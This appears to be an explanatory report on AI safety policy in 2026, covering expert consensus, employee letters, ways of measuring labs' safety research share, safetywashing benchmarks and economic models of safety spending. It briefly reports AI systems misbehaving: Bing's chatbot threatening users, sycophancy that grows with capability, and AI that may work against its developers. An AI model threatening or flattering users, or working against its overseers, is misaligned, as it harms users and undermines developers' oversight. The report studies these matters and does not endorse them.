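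The September 2026 paper covers the most disputed subject, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Chan and colleagues examine the main obstacles to it, such as diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power for experiments, and judge the evidence on each. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and admit that they have no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as long training runs would hold progress back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark could sign a text that included these caveats alongside Hinton and Bengio. On policy, Chan and colleagues agree on three urgent priorities: see what companies are automating, develop ways to steer and constrain that automation, and prepare society for the effects. They introduce most of the specific measures with "should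 consider".

### Whether policy should wait for consensus

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before they commit themselves heavily. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that year. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The full argument for waiting runs roughly like this:

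1. Strict measures, such as bans and licences, are expensive and hard to undo.
2. A government should adopt them only if they prevent more harm than they cause.
3. To judge that, it needs a reliable estimate of the marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology.
4. For extinction no such estimate exists, because there are no past cases and the experts disagree.
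5. Better evidence will arrive before the danger becomes unmanageable.
6. A government should therefore put off strict measures until the evidence is good enough.

This argument needs its fifth premise, which its proponents rarely state. Narayanan and Kapoor defend something like that premise in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly however good the technology is. They also strengthen the first premise by arguing that caution can itself do harm. Rules that restrict who may build powerful AI concentrate it in a few hands, and if AI turns out to be a normal technology, that makes society less able to cope with accidents and misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal.

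Supporters of early action mostly dispute the fifth premise. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, which measures how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, since the same chips can run more of them. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. Chan and colleagues warn that the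 estimates rest on limited data, so the calculation shows only that good evidence could come too late.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that the evidence governments are waiting for is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Past evidence is also a poor guide to new kinds of failure. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successful flights had made engineers less inclined to listen to warnings.

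The same paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with 1960s testimony against tobacco regulation and 1990 arguments against climate policy, which used strikingly similar wording. Casper and his co-authors also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that it did not list. In October 2024 its authors added a note that some affiliations were missing, but did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article with care, but they don't refute its argument. Someone with no stake in the industry could make the same argument, and Casper and his co-authors acknowledge that its supporters are a diverse group.

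Others treat the disagreement itself as a reason for caution. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that if some engineers gave a bridge a 2–20% chance of collapse and others more than 90%, the authorities would close it at once rather than wait for the engineers to agree. The comparison works for the probabilities but less well for the consequences of stopping. Drivers can usually take another bridge, whereas a long halt to AI could delay medical cures and, if only one country stopped, let its rivals take the lead. Bengio and colleagues claim that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. This is plausible for modest preparations, such as an emergency plan, but the two sides disagree about whether it is true of a ban.

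The Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban on AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only when the public strongly supports the technology and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. This applies the demand for consensus to companies that want to build AI instead of governments that want to regulate it. As long as experts disagree as widely as the surveys suggest, a consensus requirement will block whichever activity it applies to. Applying it to development rather than regulation, or the reverse, therefore needs a separate justification.

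Part of the dispute disappears when a measure makes sense to both optimists and pessimists. Bengio and colleagues, for example, proposed rules triggered by capabilities. They also proposed safety cases, structured arguments in which a developer shows that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is easier to show for a system with limited abilities, so anyone who expects AI to stay limited should expect the requirement to be light. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 "low-regret" proposals from the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research.

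Reporting duties are probably the best candidates, because they also produce the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do the research. Economists need those figures to estimate r. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group also supported policies that produce evidence faster, writing in *Science*. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals of this kind and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them.

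The argument for waiting is much weaker against disclosure requirements than against a ban or a licence. Published details can help a competitor go faster, but a government can withdraw the requirement and will learn something in the meantime. No strict measure suits everybody, because an early licensing system would do damage if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, and a late one might be useless if Hinton and Bengio are right.

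### Evidence that agreement changes anything

The best experiments on the effect of expert agreement concern the climate. In a study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message made their estimates of scientific agreement much more accurate, but it only slightly increased their own belief in climate change and their worry about it, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis worked no better.

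Campaigners on AI should expect even less from a message about extinction, because they can't report 97% agreement among experts. The closest figure in the surveys is the 72% of AI researchers who want society to give safety research higher priority. But the climate messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them, so a first message about what AI researchers think might have somewhat more effect.

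California is the clearest case of experts influencing an AI law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for recommendations. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A new bill, SB 53, was revised to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it that September. Expert advice has preceded policy in many other cases, but here the politicians said they were using it. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the report, had also co-written the 2024 article in favour of evidence-based policy. The experts didn't have to agree on the probability of extinction to recommend disclosure. The result is modest, however. Chan and colleagues include SB 53 among the laws and codes that either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

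The effect of Pacing the Frontier, the AI employees' letter of 28 July 2026, is much harder to judge. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter calling for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" (New York State Assembly, 2026). The phrase suggests that they had read the employees' letter, but they justified their demand with the alarming behaviour of AI models, which they called a warning shot. A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm this caused inside the laboratories. The incident may have influenced both the employees and the lawmakers, and the lawmakers might have written much the same letter without the employees' example.

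Companies can also influence the petitions they endorse. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the language of the petition and had already discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. If so, OpenAI's endorsement is poor evidence that the petition persuaded the company. Showing that a text changed a policy would require evidence such as an earlier draft of the policy, a citation in the final version or an official's explanation of the change.

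A letter may still matter because it shows people what others think. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Superintelligence Statement, wants the statement to create common knowledge, so that experts who privately oppose a rush to superintelligence learn how many others do too. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how the world will handle AI after Pacing the Frontier appeared, partly because of the letter and partly because of other events that summer. One forecaster's reaction is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the letter changed any minds or only revealed that minds had already changed.

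### How joint texts fail

A text attracts more signatures when people can read it in different ways. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the 2026 letter, in which signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, along with comments from some of them. Two signatories from OpenAI hold very different views. One thinks an indefinite ban on AI development may soon become desirable, while the other is "not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to many artificial superintelligences. Soares complains that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either that summer's security problems or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to make it so, because they could not have won so many signatures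 otherwise.

The letter's ambiguity left it open to misreading. It does not ask for a slowdown now, yet CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. In a June 2024 letter, current and former employees demanded specific promises from AI companies, including an end to agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, while the 2026 letter had 1,134 on its first day. Fear of one's employer explains some of that difference, since companies supported the later letter, but the earlier one also asked for far more.

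Even an agreement that seems to set a firm limit can become vague as AI advances. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The Beijing text doesn't make clear whether such supervision counts as assistance.

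Signatories may also be unrepresentative. A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 names from Anthropic, 47% of the total. The list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. In a slightly later count that thezvi reprints, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because its signatories come from all over Google, which has far more than the 10,219 employees used in the calculation. People who did not sign may still agree with the letter, so the percentages don't measure opposition. But the claim that "AI company employees want this" is based on a small minority of staff, though that minority includes many senior people.

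The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has collected more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by another group. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first to sign. The list is good evidence of broad public concern, but it provides little evidence of what scientists think.

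Readers of scientific documents may count the same experts several times. The 2024 *Science* paper has 25 authors, seven of whom also wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion. Seven of the 25 also sat on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, a researcher affiliated with Oxford and Cambridge, worked on both papers, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, the four documents are not independent findings, even if the work is excellent.

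Finally, a company can endorse a text that doesn't require it to do anything. The only request in Pacing the Frontier is to the US government. OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to the necessary tools. It didn't specify a date, sum of money or level of capability. Anthropic said it supported the petition and was glad to see broad agreement. Amodei's essay of September 2026 and the pledges after it went further. Anyone reading an endorsement should look for a named party that has to act, a deadline or trigger, and a result that outsiders can check.

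The two academic papers differ in what they propose for safety funding. Bengio and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at universities, set the one-third target for safety spending. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, contains no such figure. It suggests that governments could support safety research with tax incentives, computing power and prizes if existing incentives fall short.

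## Measuring how much goes to safety research

A safety share is the amount of safety research divided by a chosen total, with both measured in the same unit over the same period. A promise to spend a third on safety means little without a definition of safety research and of the total. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Other equally reasonable definitions would give a lower or higher figure for the same week.

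### Deciding what counts as safety research

The narrowest count includes only work on catastrophic risk, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Wider counts may add other kinds of work:

- Reliability, for example training a model to make up fewer facts.
- Content moderation, such as building filters that block hate speech or explicit images.
- Security, such as protecting a model's files against thieves.

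Each of these has some connection to catastrophic risk. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and a filter that blocks hate speech may also block questions about nerve gas. But customers pay for reliable models, and companies protect valuable files anyway, so a laboratory could do plenty of this work without worrying about catastrophe. Judging whether a laboratory neglects catastrophic risk therefore requires the narrow count. Checking it against the one-third target of Bengio and colleagues requires their wider list of nine research areas.

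Measuring safety research also requires separating it from daily operations. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. Designing a better screening system is research, but running one is a cost of using agents. A laboratory that counted that cost as safety research could raise its safety share just by using more agents.

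### Choosing the total

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the measurement choices matter. It spends $8 billion a year on compute, half for research and half to serve customers. It has 5,000 staff, including 2,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year. Its annual R&D budget is therefore $5 billion, made up of $4 billion for compute and $1 billion for researchers. It publishes 100 papers a year.

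| Work | Research compute | Researchers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | $80 million | 200 | 30 |
| Reliability | $240 million | 150 | 10 |
| Content moderation | $60 million | 100 | 3 |
| Security | $20 million | 50 | 2 |
| Everything else | $3,600 million | 1,500 | 55 |

The same year of work then gives these safety shares:

| Total | Catastrophic risk only | All four kinds of safety work |
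|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1% | 5% |
| Research compute | 2% | 10% |
| R&D budget | 3.6% | 13% |
| All staff | 4% | 10% |
| Research staff | 10% | 25% |
| Papers | 30% | 45% |

The laboratory's press office could truthfully claim 45%, and a critic could truthfully reply that the figure is 1%.

The R&D budget is the best single total for most purposes because it covers people and machines, and Bengio and colleagues used it. Research compute is easier to measure, but it understates work that depends mostly on people. In the invented laboratory, researchers on catastrophic risk use $400,000 of compute each, while those in the last row use $2.4 million. A share of staff overstates such work and misses the research that AI agents do. Papers are the easiest to count from outside, but a company has good commercial reasons to publish its safety findings and keep its best training methods secret.

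Safety's share of all compute also depends on sales. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had stayed at 6% of research compute, its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3% only because customers used more.

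The share of compute that goes to safety is also hard to define for a laboratory inside a large company, because the total could be the laboratory's compute or the whole company's. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. The rest serves cloud customers or runs things like recommendation systems. DeepMind's safety share would therefore be more than twice as high when measured against its own compute as when measured against Google's. Even DeepMind's own compute has no clear boundary, because Google's cloud division also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.

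Finally, a safety share doesn't show whether spending on safety is growing. Gan, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If safety's share had stayed constant, spending on safety compute would have quadrupled. The share would have halved even if that spending had doubled.

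### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the sample week as 13 to 20 July. During that week, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%.

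If the AI-led research is part of the total, it can't have used more than half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because 12% of half is 6% of the total. The safety share of the remaining research must have been below 6%. That would make sense if large training runs, which use a lot of compute, were mostly for improving capabilities.

Three features of the estimate limit what anyone can conclude from it:

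- It covers a single week. If a big training run had doubled the company's research compute that week, the share would have halved without any safety researcher losing a chip.
- It depends on what Gan calls best-effort labels. Nobody had sorted the work for an audit, and a person who labels a project generously can move the total.
- Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, as Soni notes. The company therefore calls its figures conservative.

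Anthropic also pointed out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety's share of its R&D budget could therefore be well above 6%, but nobody can calculate it unless Anthropic publishes staff figures. The company plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor measures like these.

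Some press reports misstated what the percentages measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". The figures were for all safety work, not just monitoring, and were shares of research compute, which is much smaller than total computing resources. If research takes two thirds of a company's compute, then 6% of all its compute is 9% of its research compute, so the mistake makes the safety effort look 50% larger than it is.

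Going from 6% of research compute to one third is a rise of about 5.6 times:

(1/3) / 0.06 ≈ 5.6.

If the company kept its total research compute fixed, other research would have to shrink from 94% to about 67% of the total, a 29% cut. If it bought extra compute for safety instead of cutting other research, safety compute would have to grow to about 7.8 times its current level, because the total would grow too. The company may be closer to the target set by Bengio and colleagues than this calculation implies, since they were writing about budgets and had a broad list of research areas in mind.

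### From research compute to all compute

Safety research's share of all compute equals its share of research compute multiplied by the fraction of all compute that goes to research. If research takes half of all compute, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total.

Financial documents give that fraction for a few companies. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using stock-market filings for the Chinese companies and press reports for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a newer breakdown for the first half of 2026, based on Anthropic's filing. The last column shows what a safety share of 6% of research compute would amount to at each company. Only Anthropic has reported such a share, so the other rows are illustrative.

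| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for users | Research fraction | 6% of research compute, as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% | about 4% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 4.7% |
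| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 5.7% |

The choice between the two totals matters a lot for a company with a large business, but hardly at all for small companies with few customers, because they spend nearly all their compute on research.

The 2026 figure for Anthropic's research is too broad, because it also includes internal use of its models, such as staff asking Claude for help with office work. If all of it were research and the July week were typical, Anthropic would have spent about $360 million on safety compute in the first half of the year. This is only a rough estimate. As Gan notes, the filing says that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware adds that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

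Outside estimates of a company's spending can also be inaccurate. Epoch AI's numbers imply that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The company's prospectus gives $12.65 billion and $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The compute estimate was only 7% too low, but the total was 23% too low. Safety research's share of total spending would have been about 30% too high if calculated from Epoch AI's total.

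### Counting publications

Most estimates of safety's share of AI research are based on papers, because anyone can count them. The best-known estimate is that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, which Bengio and colleagues used in 2024 as evidence that the field is neglected.

The share has since risen at the main machine learning conferences. In one count, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into safety, capability and two classes for related subjects such as truthfulness and fairness.

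| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The estimate of 1–3% therefore fits the period when Bengio and colleagues wrote, but it is far too low for these conferences in 2026. The count leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is also fuzzy, so a stricter or looser classifier would have produced a different share. But it probably would not have eliminated a rise this large, since the same model sorted every year's papers by the same rules.

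The number of safety papers can grow without every kind of danger getting more attention. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 deal with interpretability, but only nine with control (ways to prevent harm from an AI system that may be working against its developers) and three with biological risks. Some of this work may be too sensitive to publish or appear elsewhere.

These figures are also a poor guide to spending by AI companies. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, company or funder on a prepared list. Most of the growth came from other researchers, many of whom have far less compute than a frontier laboratory. The similarity between the 8.3% share of conference papers and the 6% share of Anthropic's research compute is a coincidence.

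*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of safety research in 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to the end of 2025. A language model estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The trends fitted to these estimates show the safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic.

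The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, but the data are too weak to support that. Anthropic had more products to announce by 2025, and every post about a coding tool lowers the safety share even if the safety teams publish as much as before. The author acknowledges this, and also that a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index. The trend may be real, but internal figures for staff or compute over several years would be much better evidence.

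### Work that makes AI both safer and more capable

All these counts depend on how a laboratory classifies research that serves both safety and capability. Suppose the invented laboratory's $240 million of reliability research serves both equally, while its other $160 million of safety compute serves safety alone. If the laboratory counts all the reliability work as safety, its safety share of research compute is 10%. If it counts half, the share is 7%. Under Anthropic's rule, which treats evenly balanced work as capability, the share is 4%. Laboratories would do best to publish the clear and mixed cases separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

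Any of these rules requires someone to judge what a project is for, and researchers have an interest in calling their work safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a more objective test by asking whether models score better on popular safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their term for passing off capability improvements as safety progress.

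The test has three steps:

1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score with principal component analysis, a method that weights the benchmarks so that the combined score separates the models as much as possible. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
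3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agree (Spearman's correlation). A result of 100% means that the more capable model always looks safer, 0% means that the rankings are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

In symbols, if B(i, j) is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j and w(j) is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model i is

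B(i, 1) × w(1) + B(i, 2) × w(2) + … + B(i, 12) × w(12).

Capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities is near or above that level is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
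| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising AI that outperforms people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
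| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A model with more general knowledge also has more knowledge of right and wrong, but it doesn't necessarily act on it.

Even the formula for a score can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the correct answers. A model can improve its Brier score by judging its own uncertainty better or just by getting more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

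One objection is that the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so that both scores rise together although neither causes the other. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by also testing 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The correlations remained high, at 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, and later safety training can't explain them.

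Ren and colleagues treat negative correlations with capabilities as a sign that a benchmark isn't open to safetywashing. This is fair, since nobody can advertise a bigger model as less sycophantic if bigger models do worse. But the −66.8% correlation for sycophancy is substantial, and suggests that sycophancy got worse as these models became more capable, so a laboratory would have to work deliberately to reduce it. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good.

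The results may also no longer hold. The chat models tested included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind the frontier models of late 2026, and someone would have to repeat the test on current models to find out whether the same benchmarks still fail. The test also covers only benchmarks, not research projects. A team may do useful work on supervising very capable AI but report its progress on a poor benchmark because no better one exists.

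Ren and colleagues go further and propose to define safety research as work whose goals can be shown by measurement to be separate from general progress in capability. The advantage is that a safety budget would pay only for things that companies would not get anyway by training bigger models. But some necessary safety work may also increase capability. For example, if AI systems do work that people can't check, developers will need some way to supervise them, and better supervision also helps to train more capable systems. Under a strict version of the definition, a laboratory that moved staff to this problem would report a lower safety share.

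Gan's economic model suggests that it is worth identifying which safety work also advances capability. In the model, a regulator fixes how a laboratory must divide its compute before knowing how safety research works, and limits how much service customers may lose. Gan tried 13 sets of assumptions, three of which let safety work advance capability too. In his main scenario, the regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points, compared with the best choice under full information. This increase disappears if the regulator learns in advance whether safety work also advances capability, but learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it at all.

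This happens because when safety compute also speeds up capability research, moving compute to safety delays new models less, so the regulator can require more safety compute for the same delay. The 5.9-point effect depends on assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed that Gan took from another group's worked example, so it is not a forecast.

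## Choosing how large the safety share should be

Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety, but judging whether that is low or high requires a target. The best-known target is one third of the AI R&D budget, and the scientists who proposed it published no calculation to support it. Two economists have derived other figures from formal models, but they had to assume how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works.

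### The proposed figures

Bengio and colleagues already asked for at least one third in the first version of their paper, as Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023) reported when it came out on 24 October. In the *Science* version, they justify this share by the stakes, by how little work there has been on many of the problems, and because they expect that more capable AI will not solve those problems by itself. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show why the minimum should be one third rather than a fifth or a half.

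Bengio and Hinton's joint paper describes a safety share of one third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two thirds go to capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending is one to two. The quoted phrase comes close to the one-to-one ratio that people sometimes attribute to Bengio and Hinton, but that ratio would require half the budget.

A week after the first version of the paper appeared, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adopted the same fraction. In its Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI R&D to safety. The statement does not mention ethical use, so it is stricter than the paper, which also counts work on bias. IDAIS also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research "in at least the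 same proportion", but did not specify the total. Like the paper, the statement does not explain how the fraction was derived.

Gan recalls that in July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to making superintelligent AI do what people intend. Because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more chips.

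A more recent proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), suggests that the US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The 25% is a share of all compute, including the compute that serves customers, so safety would get at least 83% of research compute, or five times as much as capabilities. Under the one-third target set by Bengio and colleagues, safety would get half as much as capabilities.

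The forecasters behind the proposal spent most of a week on it and offer these numbers as examples. They would first set the minimum safety share at about 5%, because the regulator could accept companies secretly using all of that for capability research. They would raise the minimum once the rules worked.

The derived figures come from Jones's *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) and Gan's November 2026 preprint.

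| Proposal | Safety share | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one third | AI R&D budget | Judgment |
| IDAIS | At least one third | Developers' AI R&D | Judgment |
| OpenAI | 20%, over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 | Company pledge |
| AI Futures Project | About 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | Judgment, offered as an example |
| Jones | At least 1% in most scenarios | National income | Derived from a model |
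| Gan | 14.8%, if held constant | All compute | Derived from a model |

### A fixed ratio when budgets grow

A simple formula, used here only as an illustration, shows when a fixed ratio between safety and capability spending makes sense. Suppose that the expected loss from AI is

V × A × k^a × s^(−b).

V is the value of what is at stake, k is spending on capabilities and s is spending on safety. The parameter A sets the general level of risk, a is how fast risk grows with capability spending, and b is how fast safety spending reduces it. Society takes k as given and chooses s to minimize the expected loss plus s.

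Another dollar for safety is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. At the best level of spending, the last dollar lowers it by exactly one dollar:

b × V × A × k^a × s^(−b−1) = 1.

Solving for s gives

s = (b × V × A)^(1/(1+b)) × k^(a/(1+b)).

The best s grows in proportion to k only if a = 1 + b. Otherwise, the best ratio of s to k changes as budgets grow.

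If a = 1, doubling capability spending doubles the danger, and if b = 1/2, safety spending must quadruple to halve the danger. With these values, doubling capability spending k multiplies the best level of safety spending s by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. If a company was right to spend $1 on safety for every $3 on capabilities, after the doubling it should spend about $1.59 for every $6, so the ratio falls from one third to about 26%.

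Bengio and colleagues' target is one-third of the whole budget, or $1 for safety for every $2 for capabilities. The next table starts from that share, on the assumption that it is right at first, and keeps b at 1/2.

| Effect of doubling capability spending on the danger | Best safety share after k doubles | Best safety share after k rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (a = 1) | 28% | 19% |
| Rises 2.8 times (a = 1.5) | 33% | 33% |
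| Quadruples (a = 2) | 39% | 52% |

Nobody has measured a or b for AI. People who expect AI systems to become abruptly more dangerous as they improve have reason to want a rising safety share, while people who expect the danger to grow slowly should accept a falling one.

The best spending also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. With b at 1/2, doubling the estimated risk raises the best s by 59%. The AI safety leaders who met in February 2026 gave a median risk estimate of 25%, about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so they should want about 16 times as much safety spending. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it suggests that no single share will satisfy everyone.

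The formula leaves out the benefits of AI and the option of spending less on capabilities. It also breaks down at the extremes, because the expected loss becomes infinite if nobody spends anything on safety.

A fixed share still has practical advantages. Safety spending rises automatically with the company's budget, and an outsider can check the share by dividing one by the other. If a company could recalculate its target every year from its own estimate of the danger, it would have a motive to underestimate the danger. A regulator could keep most of these advantages by fixing the share for a year or two and then reviewing it.

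Another option is to shift resources only when a company crosses a risk threshold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would encourage a company that crosses a threshold to move computing power and staff from the risky research to serving users, building new applications or making automated research safer. This avoids choosing a permanent share, but someone still has to decide how much to move.

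### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, a country could justify spending 5–10% of its income every year, provided that the money removes the whole risk.

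The model drops that last condition. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI over a period of ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. If people spend a share x of their income, the risk that remains is

(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx).

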